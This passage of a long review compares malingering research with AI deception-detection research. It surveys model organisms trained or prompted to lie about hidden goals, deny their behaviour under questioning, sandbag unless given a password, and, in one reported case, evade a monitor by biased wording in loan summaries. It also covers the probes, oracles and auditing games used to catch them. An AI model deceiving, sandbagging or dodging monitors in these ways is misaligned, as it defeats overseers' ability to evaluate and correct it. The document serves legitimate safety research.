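Simulation and known-groups studies can also agree on a test's sensitivity when the true value is quite different. Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of simulators and 80 per cent of suspected malingerers, and the criterion for suspicion identified 60 of every 100 real malingerers and no honest people. The test caught 48 of those 60. It may have caught none or all of the other 40, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 48 to 88 per cent. The result with simulators makes a figure near 80 per cent more plausible only if those 40 feign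 in much the same way as the simulators.

Disagreement between designs can be more useful if researchers include enough groups to trace its cause. In the Italian study, researchers could separate the effect of healthy controls from that of doubtful suspects by comparing the simulators with the patients.

When the designs disagree, the difference in specificity can matter far more to an examiner than the difference in sensitivity. In the study of inmates whom prison staff suspected, the SIMS had a sensitivity of 90 per cent in the simulation and 85 per cent with the suspects, but its specificity was 97 per cent with ordinary inmates and 40 per cent with those in psychiatric care. If 30 per cent of examinees are feigning, 93 per cent of the people flagged would be feigning on the simulation figures, but 38 per cent on the known-groups figures. Raising the known-groups sensitivity from 85 to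 90 per cent would increase that 38 per cent only to 39. An examiner on the psychiatric unit who relied on the specificity for ordinary inmates would therefore be badly misled, whichever sensitivity was correct.

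## AI models trained or instructed to deceive as test cases for detectors

Researchers who build lie detectors for AI models also need labelled examples of both deception and honesty. These labels are hard to get because a language model can give the same answer sincerely or insincerely. In one experiment described below, a model denied having a secret sales goal in two settings. The denial was a lie in one setting and true in the other, but its wording did not show which was which.

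Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. By that definition, a model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. The training may have changed its belief or taught it to repeat the sentence as a reflex. Researchers infer what a model believes from evidence, such as what it answers when nothing pushes it to lie. Africa and Mani (2026) note in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that when misbehaviour arises naturally, the ground truth is often unknown and other variables are hard to control. They and many other researchers therefore produce the misbehaviour deliberately.

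Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of a particular behaviour. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Activations are the values a model computes internally while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from those activations, such as whether the model is lying.

### Making a model organism

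In biology, a "model organism" is a species that is easy to experiment on and can help researchers understand human biology. In AI safety, the term means a model that researchers have deliberately given a known fault in order to study it. Africa and Mani credit Hubinger and colleagues with introducing the concept to the field in 2023.

The quickest way to make a deceptive model is to tell an ordinary one to deceive. Researchers can do this in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation and is normally hidden from users. Cooney and colleagues wrote 64 system prompts that encourage lying, some by direct instruction and others by pressure or role-play, and 64 that encourage honesty. They combined these prompts with trivia questions and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which they took as evidence that it believed the right answer. Half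 of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged.

A prompt affects a model only while it is present. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, note that a new conversation removes the effect, because the prompt never changed the weights. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so the behaviour lasts. For their fine-tuned organisms, Cooney and colleagues started with a prompt that described a hidden behaviour and how the model should answer questions about it. In one case, the model had to assume that the user was female but deny knowing the user's gender. Another AI model wrote about 2,000 questions for each organism, the prompted model answered them, and a third model edited the answers to make them more consistent. Cooney and colleagues then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the edited answers,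 so that it behaved the same way without any instruction. They did this for seven hidden behaviours in two versions of Qwen, an openly available model. They dropped one of the 14 combinations because it did not lie consistently.

They also checked that the hidden belief affected answers to questions unlike those in the training data. For example, they asked the models to translate sentences into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. In 78 per cent of cases, the organisms in the newer version of Qwen used the gender they had learned to assume, compared with 60 per cent for those in the older version. A correct translation does not always require assuming a gender, so even a model that fully held the belief would not reach 100 per cent.

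In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned half of their model organisms on transcripts of the behaviour. They trained the other half on generated documents, 40,000 for each behaviour, that described fictional evaluations in which the model had shown that behaviour.

Many of these model organisms admitted their hidden behaviour when asked, which made them easy to catch and poor substitutes for models that conceal their aims. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained their organisms to deny it. They used an automated system to try many ways of getting a confession, then had an AI model rewrite each confession as an answer that gave nothing away. They trained some organisms only to imitate the rewritten answers, and others with KTO, a method that also treats the original confessions as examples of what not to say. The organisms trained with KTO confessed less often.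 The early confessions also suggested that the models had some awareness of what they had learned to do.

### Blinded teams searching for hidden behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues asked human teams to work out what was wrong with a model, without telling them how it had been trained. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to pursue and conceal an objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model is scored instead of doing the task as intended. Three of the four teams found the objective.

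This was a success for the auditors, but four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. The game also included no innocent models that the teams could wrongly accuse, so the result gives some evidence about sensitivity but none about specificity.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models alongside deceptive ones. Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming on a test of ability, and it matters because developers test models for dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards are necessary. One team prepared five models, and another had to identify the sandbaggers. Two of the models underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. To qualify, a sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with the password,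 and the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 questions. The other three models were benign, but the first team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

After 160 hours of work, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and labelled all three benign models as sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, during which it could also train the models, it got two of the five right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Training was still the most useful method, because a single correct example was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. But training sometimes improved the benign models too, which made them look like sandbaggers.

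The Marks and Taylor experiments differed in the behaviour, the model and the tools, so the benign models may not explain the whole difference in results. But without the benign models, the false accusations would have gone unnoticed, just as researchers could not see how often the SIMS flags real patients when they used healthy comparison groups.

### AuditBench

Human auditing teams are expensive, and a team that has learned a model's hidden behaviour can't be tested on that model again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 model organisms for it to investigate. They trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, in four ways, combining two methods of teaching the behaviour with two methods of training the model to deny it. One organism favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, another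 gave only positive feedback to employees of the AI company Anthropic, and another invented citations on AI safety. Every organism showed its behaviour more often than the unmodified Llama model did, even after the training to deny it.

The agent questioned each organism and then listed 10 guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the 10 was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each organism with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. Its success rates with some of the additional tools were:

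| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Letting the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
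| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The second method worked well on the organism that flattered Anthropic's staff. When that model had to write a user's message, it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue to follow up. Altering the activations hindered the agent because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

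How the researchers trained an organism mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Across all tools, the agent succeeded on average 51.3 per cent of the time on organisms that had learned from documents and had been trained only to imitate the rewritten denials. It succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on organisms that had learned from transcripts and had KTO training. The best tool overall reached 86.6 per cent on the easier kind, but no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on the harder kind. A researcher who tested only the easier organisms would have recommended tools that add little to ordinary conversation on the harder ones. Coaching had a similar effect on the SIMS, which caught fewer of the students who had been taught how validity tests work.

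These percentages are closer to sensitivities than to overall accuracy, because an agent succeeds even if nine of its 10 guesses are wrong. An auditor who made the same 10 accusations against a real company's model would be wrong about nine of them.

### Lie detectors on prompted and fine-tuned models

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on both kinds of organism. One was an AI judge that read the whole transcript, including the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). Two were probes that read the model's activations, one during the answer itself and the other while the model answered the question "did you lie?" The fourth measured how strongly the model leaned towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions asked afterwards. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for the three detectors that did not read the reasoning.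 A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Prompted lying | Fine-tuned organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

All three detectors did much worse on the fine-tuned organisms, partly because of their cutoffs. Cooney and colleagues had set each cutoff so that the detector flagged 1 per cent of ordinary answers, and that level did not suit the organisms. The probe on the answer still tended to rank lies above honest answers, with an AUC of 0.75, but at its cutoff it did hardly better than chance.

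The AI judge reached 0.82 on the same organisms, but this figure is inflated because Cooney and colleagues built the organisms from transcripts whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. That favored a detector that reads the reasoning. They acknowledge this bias, which is the equivalent of criterion contamination.

### Telling FIBS

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested a different probe on seven of the same hidden behaviours, using only the newer version of Qwen. FIBS is their collection of 163,016 transcripts for training probes, each labelled by whether the model says something false that it should know to be false. Nearly all the falsehoods contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the same text, so the researchers could label them without studying a particular model's beliefs. Lies about a hidden goal cannot be identified this way, so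 the hidden behaviours were a demanding test of whether the training carried over.

The researchers asked each organism about a goal it had but was trained to deny, and about goals it did not have and could honestly deny. They kept the lies in which the model's reasoning revealed the goal and the honest denials in which the reasoning did not. Then they removed the reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The main probe was a small neural network that read activations from six of the model's layers, and they trained a separate copy for each organism.

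They compared it with two other methods. One was the model's self-report, which measures how much more probable the model makes "No" than "Yes" when asked whether it was truthful. The other was an activation oracle, an AI model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text. The AUCs, and the share of lies that the probe caught with a cutoff allowing at most 2 per cent false positives, were:

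| Hidden behaviour | Probe | Self-report | Oracle | Lies caught by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 50% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers' work | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 17% |
| Does badly at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 5% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 48% |
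| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 25% |
| Promotes Bird Labs to some customers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 94% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 40% |

The probe, which reads the model's activations, did well on most organisms. On average, though, it did no better than self-report, measured as the model's leaning towards "Yes" or "No". The probe might still be useful if a model learned to control that leaning, but this experiment did not test that.

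At the 2 per cent cutoff, a flag from the probe multiplies the odds of a lie by about 20 for the median organism, compared with 6.9 for the average PVT. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each cutoff using the same honest answers they used to measure false positives, as Becke and colleagues did with their patients, so the probe might flag more honest answers in a new sample. The probe also missed 60 per cent of the lies.

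The researchers made the Bird Labs organism themselves to check whether the probe detects lying or just the subject of the conversation. The system prompt describes the user as either an enterprise customer or a free one. With enterprise customers, the model steers questions about computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional rental company, and denies doing so. With free customers, it behaves normally, so the same denial is true. In a check on new questions, the model recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers 158 times out of 159 and never to free ones. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the false denials and 2 per cent of the true ones, which is good evidence that it responds to more than the topic. The separation was not perfect, though, because the true denials still tended to score higher than the model's other honest answers (AUC 0.75).

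The probe barely worked on the model organism that does badly at maths, and the oracle also did worst on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has a hidden goal when nothing reminds it. When they placed a maths question and the model's own wrong answer earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, which they take as support for their explanation. But the lies now followed a deliberately wrong answer, while the honest denials followed an ordinary answer, so the probe may have been detecting the earlier wrong answer as well as the denial.

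Treating a detector's failure as evidence that the model was not lying is also risky. Becke and colleagues likewise could not tell whether the four patients who failed the TOMM were feigning.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their probe with the "did you lie?" probe of Cooney and colleagues, using honest answers to control questions. Their probe had a median AUC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the older one, but did slightly worse on the maths organism. The two evaluations used different questions, training data and types of probe, and the newer probe had access to the model's reasoning in this comparison. The gap in AUC therefore does not show how the probes would compare on the same test.

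### Models told to do badly

A model told to underperform is the closest counterpart to a volunteer told to feign impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the below-chance test from neuropsychology to AI models to see whether they also avoided right answers.

Cacioli gave three small models 500 multiple-choice questions in each of four subjects: physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had 10 options, so guessing would give about 50 right answers per subject. The models answered once normally and once after a prompt telling them to deliberately underperform and act like a much weaker model. Cacioli tested each of the 12 combinations of model and subject, and used a strict threshold because there were so many tests. A model would have needed about 30 or fewer right answers in a subject to count as below chance.

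None of the 12 results was significantly below chance. The lowest was 15.6 per cent correct, or 78 right answers. Cacioli also tried other instructions, including one to pick the option least likely to be correct. The table gives the average percentage correct over the four subjects:

| Model | Normal instructions | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45% | 43% | 6% |
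| Phi-3.5-mini | 42% | 39% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40% | 26% | 21% |

The instruction to underperform had little effect on Qwen and Phi, which in most subjects gave the same answer as before to more than 70 per cent of questions. But when told to pick the least likely answer, they scored far below chance, so they could avoid correct answers when the instruction was specific enough.

Llama followed the instruction to do badly by choosing options E and F for more than half of the questions, regardless of content, rather than by avoiding right answers. On physics questions where E was correct, it scored 32.7 percentage points higher when told to do badly than when answering normally. Similarly, a person who always chose the left-hand picture on the TOMM would score about 25 out of 50, so the below-chance rule would not catch them.

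The failure to find below-chance scores is therefore only weak evidence against the method. Eight of the 12 results came from models that barely complied, so they could not show how a cooperative sandbagger behaves. The other four came from a single model with a crude strategy. Cacioli limits the finding to small models openly asked to underperform, and thinks larger ones might avoid the correct answers. Below-chance scores are also uncommon among people, so a detector based on them would miss many sandbaggers even if it worked as intended.

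In the first study, Llama's preference for E and F could have come from the way the questions were built, for example if the wrong answers at those positions were unusually tempting. Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), tested this by changing the order of the options, using the same 2,000 questions and models. In a formal manipulation check, he counted a model as having complied only if it spread its answers much less evenly over the 10 letters and lost at least five percentage points of accuracy. Only Llama passed.

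When told to underperform, Llama chose E for 51.2 per cent of the questions with the options in their original order and 49.9 per cent after the options were moved. With the options moved, it answered 72.1 per cent of questions correctly when the correct answer was at E and 4.3 per cent when it was at A. Llama was clearly choosing by position or letter rather than by content.

Cacioli reports the result of his main planned test as ambiguous. He had expected Llama to choose the same letter for more than half of the questions after the options moved, but it did so for only 37.3 per cent. The overall distribution of letters was stable, however, and he bases his conclusion on that distribution, which he had also planned to examine. Llama's preference for E was also weaker in the first study, where it chose E for 31.8 per cent of questions.

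An evaluator could look for such a sudden preference for certain letters as a sign of sandbagging, using only the model's answers. But this evidence comes from one small model and one instruction, and nobody has measured how often honest models under pressure would show the same pattern. A model that chose its wrong answers more carefully would not show it.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses another idea from psychological testing to check whether a model's pattern of right and wrong answers is unusual for its overall ability. The researchers who examined Isler's soldiers similarly compared scores on easy and hard items. The paper's check used a cutoff that flagged 10 per cent of genuine results, the false-positive rate that malingering researchers also accept. It detected models that underperformed selectively but largely missed those that underperformed on everything.

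### How the two fields correspond

The parts of a simulation study have rough equivalents in this research:

| Malingering research | AI research |
|---|---|
| Volunteer instructed to feign | Model organism, especially one that a prompt instructs to deceive |
| Coaching on how to avoid detection | Training the organism to deny its behaviour |
| Honest volunteer | Unmodified base model, or the same model without the deceptive prompt |
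| Genuine patient | Benign model with suspicious habits, or an organism's true denial |
| Manipulation check | Measured rate of the behaviour, or the gain in score from a password |
| Criterion contamination | Using a model's reasoning both to label the lies and to detect them |

Some of these comparisons come from published work. Cacioli took the below-chance test from research on malingering. Schulz and Scheuber, who examined 43 studies that describe AI systems in psychiatric terms, apply the reasoning behind performance validity tests to machines. They argue that a score is evidence of a human-like process only if researchers have ruled out other explanations, using indicators that don't depend on the score. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) suggests checking the validity of a model's self-reports before interpreting them, as clinicians do with the validity scales of the MMPI.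 It likens the effects of coaching to those of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Most of the rest of the table, including the pairing of simulators with model organisms, is an interpretation of how the studies work.

The manipulation check is the closest match. Puente-López and colleagues excluded students who had not followed their instructions, and Africa and Mani excluded models in which fine-tuning had failed to produce the intended fault. Models, like volunteers, do not always follow instructions. In another part of their work, Hollinsworth and colleagues told AI agents to carry out a hidden task while working on the user's own task. The smallest of the Qwen models began the hidden task in only 66 of 206 runs, and the largest in 349 of 350. Labelling every run by its instruction would have wrongly marked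 most of the small model's runs as deceptive. The researchers avoided this by having an AI judge label each step according to what the agent did.

The honest groups match those in malingering studies less closely. An unmodified model resembles a healthy volunteer, because it shows whether a detector reacts to the deception training at all, but not whether the detector would wrongly flag an odd but honest model, which an evaluator needs to know. Taylor's benign models with distracting habits are better for testing that, as are the true denials in the FIBS experiment. Those denials came from the same model organisms as the lies, so both carried the same traces of fine-tuning, and a probe could not succeed merely by recognising that the model had been altered.

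### What AI researchers can do that psychologists cannot

AI researchers can make an almost perfect control by copying a model exactly and changing only one copy, whereas Becke and colleagues could not randomly assign ADHD. Schulz and Scheuber compare the unchanged copy to a person's state before an illness, if a doctor could go back and examine it. Any differences between the two copies must come from what the researchers did, but they can include side effects of training as well as the intended behaviour.

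Researchers can also measure what a sandbagging model can do when it isn't underperforming. Taylor's models scored higher when given the password, which showed that they had been underperforming. Psychologists cannot measure a claimant's real memory this way, so they have to infer it from school records, daily activities and other tests.

AI researchers also have access to information that malingering examiners lack. An examiner sees answers and behaviour, while an AI researcher can record every activation and often read the model's written reasoning. This helps with labelling the test cases as well as detecting deception, although the written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. That is a particular concern when researchers have trained the model on examples of reasoning, as Cooney and colleagues did. They treat the reasoning as probabilistic evidence of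 a belief and accept that some of their labels may be wrong.

Researchers can put the same question to a model thousands of times, each in a new conversation, so the model has no memory of earlier tests. A human volunteer may notice after several hard tests that one is suspiciously easy, as Bernard thought his feigners had. But repeated questions can make a study look larger than it is. FIBS collected 2,442 lies about hidden goals, but they came from only eight model organisms, all built on the same Qwen model. The published confidence intervals reflect the choice of questions, not the choice of organisms. The study therefore provides much more evidence about these eight organisms than about how other models lie.

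## Whether detectors tested on constructed deceivers work on deception that arises by itself

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe separated true denials from false ones in models that researchers had trained to keep a secret. Developers mainly need to detect deception that a model picked up during ordinary training without anyone intending it. Critics of simulation studies doubt that students fake as claimants do, and models trained to deceive may likewise differ from models that became deceptive unintentionally. A student who fakes memory loss also knows that her memory works and wants the examiner to think otherwise, whereas researchers cannot assume that a model following an instruction to deceive knows the truth or wants anyone to believe something false.

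### Reflexes and strategies

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), who work at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to test such detectors. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A model that deceives this way might also get round the usual ways of finding and correcting bad behaviour.

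They borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. An opossum plays dead only when something threatens it, but does so by instinct. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has given its owner a false belief, though it may have learned only that whining opens the door. The last example, a poker player's bluff, is the only strategic deception, because she bluffs based on what she expects her opponent to conclude and would play differently if she expected him to see through it.

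Distinguishing the dog's behaviour from the poker player's requires an experiment. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who has plainly stopped believing it, habit is the more likely explanation. Researchers can test a model similarly by changing the prompt to indicate that its behaviour will get a different reaction, then checking whether that behaviour changes.

Many model organisms, like the dog, are probably not trying to deceive anyone. One gives wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and Smith and colleagues doubt that it is trying to make Alice believe anything. They have similar doubts about a set of models that, like Taylor's sandbaggers, hide an ability behind a password. Other cases are harder to judge. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model that summarised loan applications was rewarded in training for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised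 any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. The summaries would look the same whether it planned to hide its bias or merely acquired a habit of wording.

A habit and a plan may have nothing in common inside the model, so a probe that detects one could miss the other, and an average score over both would hide the failure. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity when their probe failed on the organism that does badly at maths. A model that discriminates by habit still harms the loan applicant it rejects. Smith and colleagues accept that such behaviour does harm, but expect that developers can correct much of it by measuring what the model does, without a lie detector.

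### Prompts that models may not believe

Researchers often use fictional scenarios to get a model to lie. MASK is a benchmark that measures whether models contradict information they have when a scenario gives them a reason to. In one scenario, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After an incident that nobody else knows about, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the facility was completely secure, and added descriptions of itself snapping to attention and keeping a calm face. MASK would mark this as dishonest, but the stage directions suggest that Gemini was writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone.

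Smith and colleagues tested how believable such prompts are by asking several Google models whether they would be likely to see each one in real use. For comparison, they also asked about prompts that real developers had written. All the models except Gemma, a smaller openly available one, rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than the developers' prompts. Because a yes-or-no question might have suggested to the models that the prompts were artificial, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the most probable job of each prompt's writer. It very often named an AI safety or machine-learning researcher for MASK, but rarely for the developers' prompts.

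These results show that the models could recognise an artificial scenario when asked about it, but the researchers concede that this does not show they had recognised it while answering the President. Still, a message telling the model to stop role-playing and describe itself almost always made it drop the character, which fits the idea that it had been playing a part.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and it said otherwise only after they gave it convincing contrary evidence or something close to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to break a model's rules. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief about itself, then "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie, and a probe trained on it as an example of lying would learn to flag sincere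 answers.

How serious this problem is depends on the subject. Cooney and colleagues assumed that a model which knew a trivia answer under a neutral prompt still knew it when told to lie. A prompt is unlikely to change a model's belief about the capital of France. It can more easily change a model's belief about its own name, since the model has little to go on except its training and the prompt.

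A deliberately wrong answer is not always an attempt to deceive. In one test, a user asked Gemma a multiple-choice question about viruses, said the right answer would help him build a biological weapon, and told it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, then wrote that it had done so deliberately to disrupt his plan. It seems to have been refusing as best it could within the format. The test has since been revised.

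### Planted beliefs

Smith and colleagues had hoped that fine-tuning would avoid these problems, and explain why they changed their minds. Training a model on examples of lying changes its behaviour but may teach it only a reflex. Training it on documents that describe an invented fact might give it a known belief to lie about, but researchers can check whether it believes the fact only with the methods they would use on any other model. One careful study found that such documents sometimes fail to implant the belief, especially when the fact is implausible.

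A third hope was to train models to hide their lies better, because many organisms confess as soon as someone asks. But a model that reliably denies its secret no longer gives researchers the usual evidence that it has one. Researchers can get around this by choosing beliefs that affect other behaviour, as Cooney and colleagues did when they checked their organisms' French translations. Examiners do much the same when they ask whether a claimant who reports severe memory loss still holds a job. Smith and colleagues consider choosing such beliefs promising, but it limits which beliefs researchers can study, and a model could still be role-playing.

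Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can check whether detectors work on strategic deception without examples confidently identified as such, and that a developer deciding whether to withdraw a product based on a probe needs to have checked. Their argument does not show that detectors fail, since a probe that learned from simple lies might also work well on complicated ones.

### Honest text that probes flag

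In *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ask for stronger evidence in research that describes AI systems in human terms such as deception or self-preservation. They distinguish claims about what a model does, what effect this has on people or systems, and why the model does it. Calling a model deceptive usually suggests a claim about why it acted as it did, but the experiment has often established only what it did.

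They supported the argument by testing two published deception probes on prompts that produce false or deceptive-sounding text without any intent to deceive. Some prompts asked for sarcasm or, as a game, for only wrong answers. Others had the model speak as a medieval peasant who would sincerely hold false beliefs, recite a deceptive line as an actor rehearsing a scene, or translate such a line. Every example counted as honest, but the probes often flagged them as deceptive. The SIMS similarly produced false positives when researchers gave it to psychiatric patients after testing it on healthy people.

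Whether some of these count as false alarms depends on the definition of lying. Under Cooney's definition, a lie needs no intent to deceive, so a model playing "wrong answers only" would be telling harmless lies, and a probe for known falsehoods should react. Reacting to the translator or the peasant is more clearly an error under either definition, because a translator asserts nothing and the peasant believes what he says.

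Gupta and colleagues also audited DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios whose creators had reported 97.1 per cent agreement with human raters. They found that 18 per cent of the scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to judge whether an answer was deceptive. Raters can agree almost perfectly even when they lack the information to judge an answer, just as Mossman's imaginary examiner could count the letters in a surname with perfect consistency.

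One objection is that insisting on better evidence can be dangerous, since companies used the same demand to delay the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues reply that weak evidence can justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reports, as long as nobody describes it as settled. This distinction is workable for detectors. An alarm from a poorly validated probe is a good enough reason to read a transcript, because a mistake wastes only a few minutes, but it is a much worse reason to announce that a model is scheming.

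### Traces of the training recipe

A detector can also succeed on a model organism by picking up traces of the training that planted the behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed random web text to 33 organisms and to the original models, and recorded how the activations differed over the first few words. These differences reflected the planted behaviour even though the text was unrelated to it. When the researchers added the differences to an organism's activations, it wrote passages much like its training data. For example, one model had acquired a love of cats from training on lists of numbers, and when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced something about a cosy cat coffee.

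An AI agent was given these clues and had to work out what each organism's training had been about. It got the broad subject right for 82 per cent of the organisms using the clues alone, and for 91 per cent when it could also have five exchanges with the model. The best agent without the clues managed 39 per cent, even with 50 exchanges. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. Such tools therefore partly detect that a model was recently trained on one narrow topic. A malingering test would have a similar flaw if it worked on students because they had all just read the same instruction sheet.

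Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, sometimes at the cost of weakening the planted belief. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined that remedy and the wider effect of the training recipe. They planted three harmless quirks: false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They made 61 organisms by applying seven recipes to two small base models. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that nearly all the organisms showed it about equally often, so stronger behaviour could not explain why some were easier to read.

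One of the recipes worked the quirk into the original developer's own training data, on the theory that a natural fault would arise in that way. The researchers also made 96 "students", models of a different type that learned the quirk only by imitating the answers of another model. They then used activation oracles, the models that answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles' average accuracy in identifying the quirk varied greatly:

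| How the model acquired the quirk | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41.1% |
| Developer's training data with the quirk worked in | 10.8% |
| Imitating an organism trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating an organism trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating an organism trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

Mixing in unrelated data was an unreliable remedy. In eight comparisons, it lowered the oracles' accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. This doesn't quite contradict Minder and colleagues, who used a different tool, and Szablewski's results with a tool closer to Minder's leaned moderately towards their conclusion. But these mixed results mean that a researcher cannot make an organism realistic for every detector by mixing in unrelated data.

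None of these quirks involves lying, and the models had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than deployed models have. The experiment is good evidence that the recipe can change a detector's score severalfold, but it is still unclear how large the effect would be for a probe that detects lies. The recipe also mattered on AuditBench, where the organisms did deny their behaviour, but Sheshadri and colleagues had not matched how often each organism showed the behaviour.

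### Damaged organisms

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tried to explain why equally strong organisms differ. They checked whether each one could still do what the original model could, and whether its reasoning and activations still looked natural. Two of Szablewski's cake organisms each showed their false beliefs about 71 per cent of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself.

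They then compared the scores of 19 of Szablewski's organisms on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the results of the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activations into the words they point towards. The logit lens tended to find more quirk-related words in organisms that scored higher on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. The correlation was 0.61 for a test of conversational ability and 0.58 for natural-looking reasoning. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the MMLU correlation is roughly 0.45 to 0.9, and even that is too narrow because the 19 organisms shared one base model and three quirks.

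Wang and colleagues found a less consistent pattern. They trained medical model organisms with biases about patients' sex, age or race, and had an AI agent investigate the 163 that had learned their bias well enough. Among organisms with the race bias, a tool related to the logit lens revealed more of the bias in those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among those with the bias about women, it revealed less in the ones that kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). The researchers note that these are only correlations. A training recipe might damage a model and hide its quirk for separate reasons, in which case repairing the damage would not make the quirk easier to find.

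Together with the work on traces, this makes results from model organisms hard to correct. Narrow training can make a planted behaviour easier to find than a natural one, but the damage it does may make the behaviour harder to find with some tools. Without knowing which effect is larger, nobody can apply a standard correction to a detector's score on a model organism. By contrast, most student simulators exaggerate, so an examiner can discount their results accordingly.

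### What organisms can still show

Constructed deceivers have helped researchers find detector failures. For example, Cooney's detectors were much less accurate on models fine-tuned to lie than on models prompted to lie. The researchers could measure this difference because they had constructed both kinds of liar and knew which answers were lies.

A detector's failure on organisms is often more informative than its success. If narrow training leaves obvious traces, a detector that fails even then is unlikely to catch something subtler. This reasoning assumes that the organism is an easy case, but a damaged organism may be a hard one. An organism that lies by reflex may also have no deceptive intent for a probe to find, in which case the probe would be correct to report none. Researchers can weaken both objections by checking that the organism has kept its abilities and that its behaviour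 changes when its expectations do.

They can also build better organisms. Wang and colleagues blend an organism's weights with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q) × W₀ + q × W₁

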